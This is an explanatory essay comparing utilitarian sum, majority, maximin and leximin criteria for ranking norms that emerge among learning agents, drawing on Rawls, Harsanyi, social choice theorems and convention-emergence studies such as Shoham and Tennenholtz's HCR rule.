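# Social welfare maximisation and Rawlsian maximin in multi-agent norm emergence: why the two criteria favour different norms

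## How norms emerge among learning agents and how they are scored

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs, or agents, that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. The agents may be simulated drivers, warehouse robots or language models working as a team. When agents interact repeatedly, they tend to settle into shared ways of behaving, called norms, such as keeping to one side of the road. Researchers study both how norms arise and which ones a designer should want. To compare norms, a designer needs a welfare criterion, a rule that ranks norms by how well the agents do under them. The usual criteria rank norms by total benefit or by what most agents prefer. An alternative, which goes back to the political philosopher John Rawls, ranks them by how well the worst-off agent does. These criteria can rank the same two norms in opposite orders.

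### What counts as a norm

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, define a behaviour as a condition paired with an action. A norm is a behaviour that a society has adopted. In their simulated berry harvest, one norm is roughly that an agent throws a berry if its health is high, it carries a medium number of berries and its neighbour is doing badly. The condition matters as much as the action because it often determines who bears the burden of the norm and who benefits.

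Emergent norms grow out of repeated local interaction rather than being written down. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, contrast them with explicit rules backed by sanctions or institutions, which another line of research studies. Norm emergence is the spread of a behaviour through such interaction until a set share of the agents follows it. Some researchers use "norm" only where others punish a breach, and "convention" where a breach only leads to failed coordination. Marchant, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Destabilising Conventions using Temporary Interventions*, draw this distinction but note that much of the literature ignores it. It makes little difference when ranking norms by their results, because punishment and failed coordination, such as a collision, both lower an agent's payoff.

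### From repeated encounters to a norm

In the basic setup of Sen and Airiau's *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, an agent repeatedly plays a small game against many different partners, one round per encounter. It therefore learns which actions work well against the population as a whole rather than against one particular opponent. The hard cases are games with several equally good solutions, where no agent can work out alone which one to choose.

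Driving is the stock example. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Emergence of Social Norms through Collective Learning in Networked Agent Societies*, placed 100 agents on a network in which each had about twelve neighbours. An agent could drive on the left or the right. Two agents on the same side got a payoff of 1 each, and two on different sides got −1 each. The agents used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and payoff. A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of what each action pays, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then explores by trying one at random. After each encounter it corrects the estimate for the action it took. In a one-round game, with the learning rate of 0.1 that Yu and colleagues used, the correction is:

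new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (payoff − old estimate)

Suppose an agent starts with both estimates at 0, drives on the left and meets another agent doing the same. The payoff of 1 raises its estimate for left to 0.1. If the next agent it meets drives on the right, the payoff of −1 lowers that estimate to −0.01, so right, whose estimate is still 0, now looks better.

The norm comes from the agents' effects on one another's estimates, not from any one agent's calculation. If a share p of them drives on the left, the average reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, for driving left and 1 − 2p for driving right. At an even split, both rewards are 0. Once chance has put 60 agents in 100 on the left, the reward is 0.2 for driving left and −0.2 for driving right, so more agents move left and the gap widens.

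In 1,000 runs with random pairs of neighbours, a norm always emerged, and it took 33 steps to do so. The norm was left in 506 runs and right in 494. When each agent instead worked out its best reply to each neighbour and took the most common one, a norm emerged in 7 steps. Yu and colleagues call this method "majority voting", but the agents do not vote on which norm is better for the population.

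Luck decides which side of the road agents settle on, which does no harm because both norms give everyone the same payoff. The same feedback operates in games where the possible norms give agents unequal payoffs, but there it doesn't guarantee that the norm will be fair or productive. An agent may even keep to a norm that serves it badly, because it would do worse still by breaking the norm alone. Woodgate and colleagues warn that purely self-interested agents may arrive at norms that exploit some agents for the benefit of others.

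Agents built on language models seem to learn norms more narrowly. In experiments with *NormGym* (2026), a testbed where such agents must learn a community's unfamiliar norms, they learned from their own violations but not from watching others follow or break the norms. Training did little to change this.

### The 90% threshold

Yu and colleagues counted a norm as established once at least 90% of the agents took the same action. This threshold is common in the field and dates back to Kittock's 1995 work. Marchant and colleagues require that 90% of the agents that are free to change their action choose the same one when they are not exploring.

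The clause about exploring matters because agents in their own simulations chose among ten actions and explored a quarter of the time. Even an agent that had settled on one action took it only 77.5% of the time, so a count of observed actions would rarely reach 90%. Marchant and colleagues, who work from observed choices, therefore set their threshold at 90% of 77.5%, or about 70%. In groups of four or five agents, the 90% threshold requires unanimity, because one dissenter lowers agreement to 80% or less.

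They also object that the 90% test gives no information about a norm that is still forming or already in decline. Norms can decline when a committed minority rejects them. Shymanski, Springer and Sen cite estimates that a minority of 20–30% can overturn an established convention. In their own model, the minority moves around and never gives in, and in many configurations it inevitably overturned the convention given enough time.

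Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, set no threshold. They argue that agents may behave alike because they imitate one another, or because it benefits them, without sharing any view of how one ought to behave. They had twelve language-model agents play 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Each agent put some of its 10 units into a pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. After each round, the researchers privately asked each agent what contribution was typical and what contribution was acceptable. When the agents could talk before contributing, the standard deviation of their answers about what was typical fell from 0.85 units in the first three rounds to 0.10 in the last three. Their answers about what was acceptable stayed further apart, with the standard deviation falling from 1.01 to 0.32.

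That is a good reason not to treat 90% adoption as proof that the agents share a standard, or as a forecast that the behaviour will last. It matters less for ranking norms by payoff, because payoffs depend on what the agents do.

### Four criteria

A payoff is a number that measures how well an agent does under a norm or after an action. In a population of n agents, uᵢ(A) is the payoff of agent i under norm A. The criteria compare norm A with norm B as follows.

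- The sum criterion, also called utilitarian or social welfare maximisation, ranks A higher if its payoffs add up to more: u₁(A) + … + uₙ(A) > u₁(B) + … + uₙ(B).
- Majority rule ranks A higher if the agents with uᵢ(A) > uᵢ(B) outnumber the agents with uᵢ(B) > uᵢ(A), however much each gains or loses.
- The maximin criterion ranks A higher if its worst-off agent gets more: min uᵢ(A) > min uᵢ(B). The worst-off agent need not be the same one under both norms.
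- Leximin is maximin with a way to break ties. Sort the payoffs under each norm from lowest to highest and go up the two lists together. At the first position where they differ, the norm with the higher number wins.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Rawls endorsed the leximin version, but for basic goods rather than welfare. The economist John Harsanyi defended maximising the sum of welfare with much the same thought experiment as Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be.

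In an example with five agents, norm A gives payoffs of (10, 10, 10, 10, 1) and norm B gives (7, 7, 7, 7, 5). A wins on total payoff, 41 to 33, and by majority, since four of the five agents do better under it. B wins under both maximin and leximin because its lowest payoff is 5, compared with 1 under A.

Moving from A to B takes 3 from each of four agents, 12 in all, and gives the fifth agent 4. The sum criterion rejects this move because 12 is more than 4. Maximin ignores the size of the loss, so B would still win if the four agents were getting 1,000 each under A. Arrow (1973) makes the general point in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* that any benefit to the worst-off, however small, outweighs any loss to someone better off, provided the loss does not push that person below the level of the worst-off. The only limit on the losses is therefore that nobody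 else may fall to the old minimum. A norm that paid all five agents 1.1 would still beat A under maximin, although four agents would lose 35.6 in total and the fifth would gain only 0.1.

Leximin changes none of this, because it differs from maximin only when the minimum is tied. Suppose norm C gives payoffs of (12, 12, 12, 5, 5). Its lowest payoff is 5, the same as B's, so the two norms tie under maximin. Leximin ranks B higher because B's second-lowest payoff is 7 and C's is 5, even though C has the higher total, 46 to 33.

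All of this arithmetic assumes that one agent's 5 means the same as another's. Majority rule can do without that assumption, since it uses only each agent's own ranking of the norms, although with three or more norms its verdicts can run in a circle. The other criteria need more, and they need different things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the sum requires comparable gains and losses, while maximin requires comparable levels. The five agents show the difference:

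- Add 20 to the fifth agent's payoff under both norms, as if its scale had started from a different zero. The sum still favours A by 8. The lowest payoff is now 10 under A and 7 under B, so maximin switches to A.
- Replace every payoff by its natural logarithm, which keeps all the levels in order but shrinks differences at the top. Maximin still favours B. The totals become 9.21 for A and 9.39 for B, so the sum switches to B.

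In a simulation, the designer sets the payoffs and so also determines how one agent's payoff compares with another's. Social welfare maximisation and Rawlsian maximin both rely on this comparison, so their judgments of a norm are only as reliable as the payoff scale.

### When the criteria agree

If each norm pays all agents equally, the two criteria rank norms identically. A norm that pays each of n agents x has a total of n times x and a minimum of x, and every agent prefers the norm with the larger x. Garrido-Merchán (2026) makes the same observation in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* about common-payoff games, in which all agents receive the same payoff. The objective in these games is unambiguous, and the remaining difficulty is getting the agents to settle on the same solution. Much of the early work on norm emergence used games like the driving game, where each of the two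 norms pays everyone 1. Such games are useful for studying how fast a norm emerges, but not for distinguishing between the criteria.

The sum and maximin can agree even when payoffs are unequal, and they often do, because helping the worst-off may also raise the total. Norm D gives payoffs of (9, 9, 9, 9, 8). Compared with A, four agents lose 1 each and the fifth gains 7, so the total rises from 41 to 44 and the minimum from 1 to 8. Only majority rule still favours A. Arrow noted that in the extreme case where everyone's satisfaction rises together, the sum and maximin favour the same policies.

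The prisoner's dilemma is another game where both criteria favour the same outcome. In Garrido-Merchán's version, two agents who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Mutual cooperation has both the highest total and the highest minimum. Game theorists also use "maximin value" in a different sense, to mean the highest payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In this game that value is 1, which an agent secures by defecting, whereas Rawlsian maximin favours mutual cooperation.

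### Where a criterion enters a system

A welfare criterion can enter a multi-agent system in four places:

1. Each agent's own reward. The designer adds a term to the reward the agent learns from, a technique known as reward shaping, so that the agent gains or loses according to what its action does to others.
2. A shared reward. All agents receive the same number, for example the sum of everybody's payoffs.
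3. A designer's choice among norms. Several norms are possible, and a person or a program outside the population keeps the one that scores best.
4. A measurement taken afterwards. The agents learn in whatever way they learn, and the researcher then computes the total, the lowest payoff (often under the name of minimum experience) or a measure of inequality.

Measuring outcomes by a criterion, unlike putting it in the agents' rewards, does not change their behaviour, so a high score on a criterion does not show that the agents pursued it. Woodgate and colleagues put maximin into each agent's reward, then measured both the minimum experience and the total. Both were higher than among the comparison agents. The higher total should not be read as a success for the sum criterion, because the agents that achieved it had a maximin term in their reward.

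Putting a criterion into an agent's own reward also weakens it, because the agent can trade it off against other rewards. Woodgate and colleagues' agents earn 0.4 for an action that improves the lowest well-being in the group and 0.8 for eating a berry, so one berry is worth two such improvements. Maximin as a ranking of norms puts the worst-off first however much others lose, but an agent with a maximin term in its reward may still choose to eat instead of helping them.

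A shared reward causes a different confusion. If the designer gives all five agents the total payoff as their reward, each receives 41 under norm A and 33 under norm B. Because every agent receives the same reward, the two criteria seem bound to agree, but the fifth agent's own payoff is still 1.

The designer's choice among norms is the closest of the four to what Rawls had in mind. Arrow stressed that Rawls meant his principles for choosing social institutions, not for making each decision about who gets what. A norm that governs thousands of encounters resembles an institution, while a single throw of a berry does not. An argument for using maximin to choose norms therefore doesn't by itself justify building maximin into every action an agent takes.

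## Harsanyi and Rawls: two rules from one thought experiment

Suppose the five agents of the earlier example must choose between norm A, with payoffs (10, 10, 10, 10, 1), and norm B, with payoffs (7, 7, 7, 7, 5), before they learn which payoff each will receive. No agent can then favour a norm merely because that agent would do better under it. Harsanyi and Rawls both used a choice of this kind to work out which rules are fair. Harsanyi's version leads to the norm with the highest average payoff, which is A, while Rawls's leads to the norm with the best outcome for the worst-off agent, which is B.

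Harsanyi set out his version of the thought experiment in papers from 1953 and 1955. Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, imagined self-interested people who must agree on how to judge complaints about their institutions before they hear any. The agreement will bind them in circumstances they cannot foresee, so nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) calls this situation the original position and puts the people in it behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, aims or attitude to risk.

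### Harsanyi's equal chances

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, restated his argument while criticising Rawls. A wealthy capitalist who supports capitalism because it makes him wealthy is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgment, he must choose as if he had the same chance of ending up in every position. With n people, that chance is 1/n. Harsanyi also assumes that the chooser maximises expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

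(1/n) × u₁ + … + (1/n) × uₙ = (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n

The expected utility of a norm is therefore the average utility of the people who live under it. This average is 8.2 for norm A and 6.6 for norm B, so the chooser chooses A.

Average and total utility rank norms identically when the number of agents is fixed, but they can differ when a norm changes that number. Ten agents with a utility of 5 each have a higher average than twenty agents with 3 each, but a lower total. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would reject total utility because it can favour endless population growth at an ever lower average. He treated average utility as the more serious rival to his own view.

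To assign the utilities in the formula, the chooser has to imagine each position with the tastes of the person in it, not the chooser's own. In Harsanyi's example, whether it is fair to feed students a diet rich in fish depends on whether they like fish. The sizes of these utilities come from choices between gambles. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must, on this theory, value $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as $5.

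Harsanyi's 1955 paper also contains an argument that doesn't use the veil. If individual and social preferences all obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes that this result allows some people to count for more than others. Harsanyi made the weights equal by assuming an equal chance of being anyone.

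### Rawls's guaranteed minimum

Rawls reconstructed the argument for maximising average utility and rejected its last step. He imagined a newcomer choosing which society to join. As long as the newcomer knows something about their own abilities and about the societies, the probabilities they assign to outcomes are based on evidence. Behind a complete veil of ignorance, they can rely only on the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no evidence favouring any of them. Rawls argued that people in the original position would discount such probabilities, because the choice is final and they must be able to justify it to their descendants.

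They would then need a rule that works without probabilities. One candidate is the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, which compares options by their worst outcomes. Rawls did not think it a good rule in general. He thought it reasonable in situations with three features:

- The chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
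- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the original position has all three to a high degree. The people in it would choose two principles. The first guarantees everyone equal basic liberties and takes priority. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, a condition called the difference principle, and are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity. Rawls avoided calling the difference principle the maximin criterion, partly because the name might suggest that it depends on an extreme fear of risk. As a way of ranking norms, maximin is roughly the difference principle without the liberties and opportunities that take priority over it.

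The difference principle allows inequality that benefits the worse-off. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and the better-off group's payoff x determines the other group's payoff y through the formula y = x − x²/20. At x = 0, both groups get nothing. Raising x at first raises y too, perhaps because higher rewards work as incentives, until y peaks at 5 when x is 10. The difference principle favours this point. The sum of the payoffs keeps rising until x is 20, where the worse-off group is back at 0 and the total is 20 instead of 15. The formula is invented, but Rawls explained the principle with curves of the same general shape.

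Rawls also had arguments that do not depend on risk. One, which concerns what he called the strains of commitment, is that people should not agree to terms they could not keep if they turned out to be worst-off. Under the average principle, they may have to accept lower prospects for life because others gain more. This argument depends on human psychology, so it applies only partly to software. A simulated agent feels no resentment, but it may abandon a norm when another action has a higher payoff.

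### Where the derivations part

The first disagreement is about probability. Harsanyi argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities, at least implicitly. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Picking the first implies that you put the candidate's chances at one half or more, and picking the second implies one half or less. He argued that following maximin likewise amounts to giving the worst outcome a probability of one, or nearly one.

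An expected-utility maximiser would have to be pessimistic to agree with maximin in the five-agent example. Let p be the probability of being the fifth agent, which is 20% if the chooser is equally likely to be any of the five. The expected payoff is 10 − 9p under norm A and 7 − 2p under norm B, so B is better only if p exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Maximin also ranks a norm that pays everyone 1.1 above norm A, and an expected-utility maximiser would do the same only if p were at least about 99%.

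This is a strong argument against maximin as a general rule for decisions, but Rawls had already conceded that point. It is a weaker argument for equal chances, because it shows only that a consistent chooser acts as if they held some probabilities, not that those probabilities must be 1/n. Harsanyi noted that the equal chances can also express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same initial weight. Rawls similarly objected that the appeal to equal chances is an indirect way of stipulating the average principle. If so, the thought experiment cannot prove to someone who thinks impartiality requires something else that maximising average utility is fair.

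The second disagreement is about risk. Rawls objected that utilities derived from gambles reflect people's attitudes to risk, which he thought had no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that these utilities measure how much people care about different goals. Rawls also observed that average utility comes close to the difference principle when choosers are very averse to risk. Suppose the five payoffs are amounts of a resource and the chooser's utility is the natural logarithm of the amount. With an equal chance of each payoff, the expected utility is 1.84 under A and 1.88 under B, so the chooser takes B without using maximin. A designer who follows Harsanyi therefore has to decide whether a simulation's payoffs already measure utility or are only amounts of something such as berries.

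The third disagreement is about who is choosing. Harsanyi's chooser might become anyone, and would take on that person's aims, so the chooser adds up utilities that reflect different people's aims. Rawls doubted that this sum means anything, because the chooser seems to have no aims of their own. The people in Rawls's original position know that they have fundamental interests, but not which ones, so they protect the liberties they would need to pursue them. The disagreement matters less for simple artificial agents whose designer has given them all the same kind of payoff.

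Rawls's three conditions are more useful to the designer of a simulation than the dispute over the veil. The designer can often find out how many agents a norm will leave in each position, and then the first condition fails. The other two depend on what the payoffs stand for. If a payoff of 1 means that the fifth agent starves, while 5 keeps it alive and anything more is a luxury, there is a good case for B. If the payoffs are minutes saved on a journey, it is hard to see why four agents should give up 3 minutes each so that the fifth can save 4 more.

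### The minority objection and diminishing returns

A person can reasonably accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, because the same person experiences both. Rawls argued that classical utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a whole society, where one person may bear the loss and another enjoy the gain. In his words, it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Under norm A, the fifth agent gets 4 less than under B so that the others can have 3 more each, and it receives nothing in return.

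*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises a related objection in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. The paper rejects the idea that a system serving many people should simply satisfy their aggregate preferences. It proposes that the people affected negotiate and agree on the standards for each role an AI system fills. This resembles Rawls's procedure, but it does not require maximin.

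Utilitarians typically reply that maximising the sum of welfare usually favours equality anyway, because of diminishing returns. The economist Amartya Sen (1974) analysed the division of a fixed income among people who each gain less from an extra unit as they get richer. If income affects everyone's welfare in the same way, moving a unit from a richer person to a poorer one adds more welfare than it removes. Suppose welfare is the square root of income and two people share 100 units. An equal split gives each a welfare of 7.07, or 14.14 in total, while giving everything to one person yields a total of 10. The equal split is therefore best under both the sum and maximin.

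The reply fails when people differ in how much welfare they get from income. Suppose the second person gets only half as much welfare as the first from any amount. Total welfare is then highest when the second person also gets less income, with 80 units for the first person and 20 for the second, which gives welfare levels of 8.94 and 2.24. Maximin reverses the shares, which gives each person a welfare of 4.47 but lowers total welfare by a fifth.

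Rawls had a further objection, which applies even when the calculation favours equality. A utilitarian can condemn slavery on the grounds that the losses to the slave and the rest of society exceed the slaveholder's gains. Rawls thought those gains should not count at all, because they rest on a principle that slaveholder and slave could not both accept. Diminishing returns may change the result, but the gains are still counted. Maximin alone could also favour slavery, if every alternative left someone with a lower payoff than the slave's. In Rawls's later theory, the principle of equal liberty comes first and is meant to rule slavery out.

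Rawls linked his view to Immanuel Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never only as means. Harsanyi found this link forced. He argued that we treat people as mere means when we use their bodies or abilities for others, not when we deny them a resource to which they had no prior claim. And if refusing a small benefit to the worst-off did treat them as mere means, refusing a large benefit to someone else would do so even more. Harsanyi's reply works well for norms that divide up a resource, but it is less convincing for norms that make some agents work for the benefit of others.

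### Harsanyi's counterexamples and the scope of the principle

In Harsanyi's best-known counterexample, a doctor has two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer but would live several months longer with the drug. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, while utilitarianism and common sense favour the patient who can recover. In another example, society can spend a surplus either on teaching an exceptionally gifted person higher mathematics or on training that would slightly help a person with a severe intellectual disability. The difference principle again seems to require the option with the smaller benefit, in this case the training.

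Rawls answered in 1974 that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle" and so wasn't meant for a doctor choosing between patients or a university dealing with its students. Harsanyi thought this a poor defence, because a country must also decide whether scarce medical resources should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that choice affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked whether Rawls really believed that moral principles change once a situation involves more than some number x of people.

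Harsanyi took "macro" to mean large, but in Rawls's book the distinction is mainly about what the principle is used to judge. The difference principle applies to the basic structure of society, including its constitution and main economic and social institutions. It compares representative positions, such as that of an unskilled worker, rather than named individuals. It measures these positions by primary goods, the things people want whatever else they want, such as income, wealth and opportunities. Rawls also limited the least advantaged group to people whose misfortunes fall within a "normal range", so a terminal illness does not by itself put someone in that group.

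This largely answers the example of the doctor but not the national version, because health and education policy are much closer to the basic structure. Leaving severe illness and disability out of the comparison also avoids the hard cases without resolving them. Harsanyi's examples remain strong objections to maximin as a general moral rule, and all of them apply to a designer who borrows maximin without Rawls's restrictions.

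Rawls raised the worry that a billion dollars for the better-off could depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replied that such choices do not arise in practice, because equal liberties, open positions and competition keep inequalities in check. A simulation need not have any of these restraints. If its payoff table offers a choice between a penny for the worst-off and a billion dollars for the better-off, maximin will select the norm that gives the worst-off the penny.

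### From institutions to single actions

Rawls's restrictions also bear on agents that apply maximin to each action. He thought we should judge the system of rules under which people act, and that it was a mistake to require every transaction, viewed in isolation, to be just. Suppose two agents pass through a door together each day, and the one who holds it loses 1 while the other gains 3. If they take turns, each gains 2 every two days, so maximin applied to the norm favours taking turns. But an agent that applies maximin to each action compares (−1, 3) with (0, 0) and lets the door close every time.

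Rawls allowed that maximising the sum of utilities might suit some single decisions. If people who do not cooperate must divide goods that none of them produced, he thought it natural to go by their desires and needs, or even to maximise total satisfaction. Agents that share a norm usually cooperate, so this exception covers isolated handouts and not the norm itself.

Rawls also discussed an argument by the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth that self-interested people would agree to maximise total welfare because doing so would serve each of them best over many decisions. The argument works if each decision has small, independent effects and people move between positions at random for long enough that gains and losses even out. Rawls considered these assumptions wildly unrealistic for a society, where people's starting positions have lasting effects, but the designer of a simulation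 can make them true. If chance decides each round which of the five agents gets the lowest payoff, then over many rounds each agent averages about 8.2 under A and 6.6 under B. Maximin then favours A when applied to long-run payoffs, but B when applied to any single round.

An agent can still be rewarded for helping the worst-off, but experiments would have to test whether such a reward produces norms with a high minimum.

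### Comparing gains and comparing levels

Rawls also claimed that the difference principle relies less on comparing people's welfare. Once we have identified the worst-off position, we need only know which arrangement is better for the person in it. Harsanyi replied that people compare gains all the time, for instance when they decide which friend would enjoy a present more. Still, he accepted that maximin was a useful approximation in work on taxation and income distribution because it depends relatively little on detailed comparisons.

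In the late 1970s, economists worked out what each kind of comparison implies. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) showed that if only gains can be compared between agents, a criterion that meets a few basic conditions must be the sum of payoffs. The criterion must depend only on payoffs, treat all agents alike, and rank a norm higher if it benefits someone and harms nobody.

In the two-agent case of the argument, one norm gives payoffs of (4, 0) and another gives (2, 2). If only gains matter, subtracting 2 from the first agent's payoff under both norms doesn't change their ranking. This leaves (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are the same payoffs with the agents swapped, so a criterion that treats agents alike must rank them equally. The original norms, which both have a total of 4, must therefore also tie. Raising (4, 0) to (4, 1) breaks the tie in favour of the higher total.

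If only levels are comparable, changing the payoffs without changing their order cannot change how a criterion ranks the norms. A criterion that ranks (10, 1) above (7, 5) must then also rank (7.1, 1) above (7, 5), however small the better-off agent's gain, while one that ranks (7, 5) above (10, 1) must also rank it above (1,000, 4.9). When two agents' interests conflict in this way, the criterion must either always favour the better-off agent or always favour the worse-off one. Peter Hammond (1976) proposed an equity condition under which the worse-off agent's preference prevails if that agent is worse off than the other under both norms and only these two are affected. With more agents, and similar basic conditions, the result is leximin.

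This is why, in the five-agent example, shifting the fifth agent's scale changed only maximin's verdict, while taking logarithms changed only the sum's.

A designer may be able to compare agents' gains without being able to compare their levels of welfare, or the reverse. For example, a designer may know how many minutes a norm saves each of two couriers but not which courier is better off, and can then use the sum but not the minimum. With two robots of different makes, the designer may know which is closer to shutting down but not how to weigh an extra hour of running time for one against an hour for the other, so only the minimum is usable.

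Robert Deschamps and Gevers (1978) showed that when both gains and levels are comparable, as they are when a designer puts all payoffs on one scale, conditions of this kind leave only leximin and the sum, apart from how the sum breaks ties. Eric Maskin (1978) showed that requiring continuity leaves only the sum. Continuity means that a tiny change in payoffs cannot reverse a strict preference. Leximin is not continuous. It ranks B above norm C, which pays (12, 12, 12, 5, 5), but if C's two lowest payoffs rise to 5.001, it ranks C higher.

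Plain maximin passes the continuity test but violates another of Maskin's conditions, that agents who fare the same under both norms should not affect the verdict. If a sixth agent gets 0 under both A and B, the minimum is 0 under both, so maximin ranks them equally, while leximin still favours B and the sum still favours A. In a large simulation, a single agent with the same lowest payoff under every norm makes the minimum useless for choosing between them.

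## Conventions settled by accumulated reward and by majority vote

The sum and maximin criteria both require comparing payoffs across agents. Two well-known methods for getting a population to settle on a norm do not, because each agent uses only its own experience. In one, each agent chooses the action that has earned it the most. In the other, each agent works out its best reply to each neighbour and takes the most common one. Woodgate and colleagues list both among the traditional approaches that maximise social welfare, which describes some of their outcomes but not how either method works.

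### Highest cumulative reward

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, want a rule that a designer can give to agents before knowing what they will have to agree on. They imagine factory robots that have been working for five years when a new set of parts arrives. Either of two attachment widgets would work, but two robots that use different widgets face a high conversion cost when they join their parts. The widgets are only three years old, so the designer could not have told the robots which one to use. The rule therefore cannot name particular actions or agents. Shoham and Tennenholtz also require it to be local, so an agent may use only its own past actions and the payoffs from them.

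Their rule is called highest cumulative reward, or HCR. It works as follows:

1. Two random agents meet, and each plays its current action.
2. Each agent records its action and its payoff.
3. Each agent adds up what it has earned from each action over the last m rounds.
4. If the other action has a higher total than the current one, the agent switches. If the totals are equal, it stays.

Suppose a match pays 1 and a mismatch pays −1. A robot using widget A meets one robot with A and then two with B. Its total for A goes from 1 to 0 to −1, which is below the 0 for the untried widget B, so it switches to B. It then meets two robots with A. Its total for B falls to −1, which ties with A, and then to −2, so it switches back to A.

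By then the robot has met three users of A and two of B, and it now uses A, the more common widget. Its total for A is the number of A-users minus the number of B-users it met while using A, and its total for B is the number of B-users minus the number of A-users it met while using B. Subtracting the second total from the first gives all the A-users it has met minus all the B-users. So in this game, HCR is the same as copying the action most often seen in others, which Shoham and Tennenholtz call external majority.

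Language models do something similar in naming games, where pairs of agents try to say the same word. In the games studied in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), agents choose between two words using a memory of recent outcomes, with no reward for agreement across the population. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that language models tend to repeat the majority word in their memory, and that larger models do so more strongly. In mixed populations, the stronger model's word takes over. A convention can therefore spread because some agents stick to it more strongly, rather than because it suits more of them.

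### What the convergence proof covers

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that HCR leads to a convention in a class of two-action games they call social agreement games. In these games, each agent gets x if both choose the first action and y if both choose the second. If they choose differently, one gets u and the other gets v. None of the four payoffs may be zero, at least one of x and y must be positive, and at least one of u and v must be negative. If x and y are both positive, they must be equal.

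In these games, the probability that the population has reached a convention approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows, and the agents never leave a convention once they reach it. The proof assumes more than four agents, each with a memory longer than the number of agents. It shows that some sequence of meetings leads to a convention from any starting point. For example, two robots with the same widget might keep meeting until all the others have forgotten their past, and one of them might then win over the rest one by one. Such a sequence is very unlikely in any given stretch of time, but it is almost certain to occur eventually. The proof's bound on the waiting time is exponential, so it gives little idea of how fast HCR works in practice.

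The speed of any local rule is also limited, because an agent that has met nobody still has its initial action, which may be the wrong one. With n agents and one meeting per round, the time needed to reach a convention grows at least in proportion to n log n. For 100 agents, the expected number that have met nobody drops below one only after about 230 rounds.

In simulations of the coordination game, HCR came close to this limit. Shoham and Tennenholtz ran 4,000 trials with 100 agents and 800 rounds, which gave each agent about 16 meetings. With full memory, more than 85% of the agents agreed on an action in 3,010 trials. When agents wiped their memory each time they switched actions, the number rose to 3,298. Forgetting helps because old payoffs reflect a population that has since changed. A memory of 2n to 3n rounds worked best, where n is the number of agents, which covers four to six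 of each agent's meetings.

HCR did much worse in the prisoner's dilemma. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's version, two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets −3. The theorem guarantees that cooperation will eventually emerge, because defectors who keep meeting one another build up losses and switch. In practice, this took so long that Shoham and Tennenholtz considered HCR useless for most purposes in this game.

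The theorem covers only symmetric games, in which agents that act alike get the same payoff, so the sum and maximin must rank conventions that everyone follows in the same order. It also requires two positive conventions to have equal payoffs, which excludes any choice between a good convention and a better one. The theorem therefore cannot predict what HCR would do in games where the two criteria conflict.

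### Whose reward the rule counts

The "cumulative reward" in the rule's name is the agent's own. An HCR agent never learns what reward its partner received, so it cannot maximise the total across agents. When a population of HCR agents reaches the highest total, it does so because the action that is most rewarding for each agent is also most rewarding for the others.

Unlike the sum criterion, HCR also depends on where zero lies on the payoff scale. Adding 2 to every payoff leaves the sum's ranking of norms unchanged, but it can make a negative payoff positive, so that an HCR agent keeps an action it would otherwise abandon. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge that their class of games depends on the distinction between positive and negative rewards.

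*Community-Centred Agents and Emergent Social Conventions* (Swerdfeger, 2008), a student paper, describes the highest cumulative reward (HCR) rule as self-interested and compares it with a majority rule and a utilitarian rule. A utilitarian agent chooses the action that would have given itself and its past partners the highest combined payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma with 2,000 agents, all the utilitarian agents cooperated and got −1 each. Under HCR, only 61% of the agents were using the more popular action after 250 rounds, and the average payoff was −2.22.

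This test put HCR at a disadvantage because no payoff in the game was above zero. Whatever an HCR agent did, it built up losses and soon switched, and about a third of the agents changed their action in each round. Shoham and Tennenholtz's theorem also doesn't cover this game, although it would if 2 were added to every payoff. Swerdfeger's results for the coordination game are harder to interpret. All three rules should choose the same action except in ties, yet agreement was 79% under HCR, 55% under the majority rule and 94% under the utilitarian rule. Details of the program probably caused those differences.

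### Two meanings of maximin

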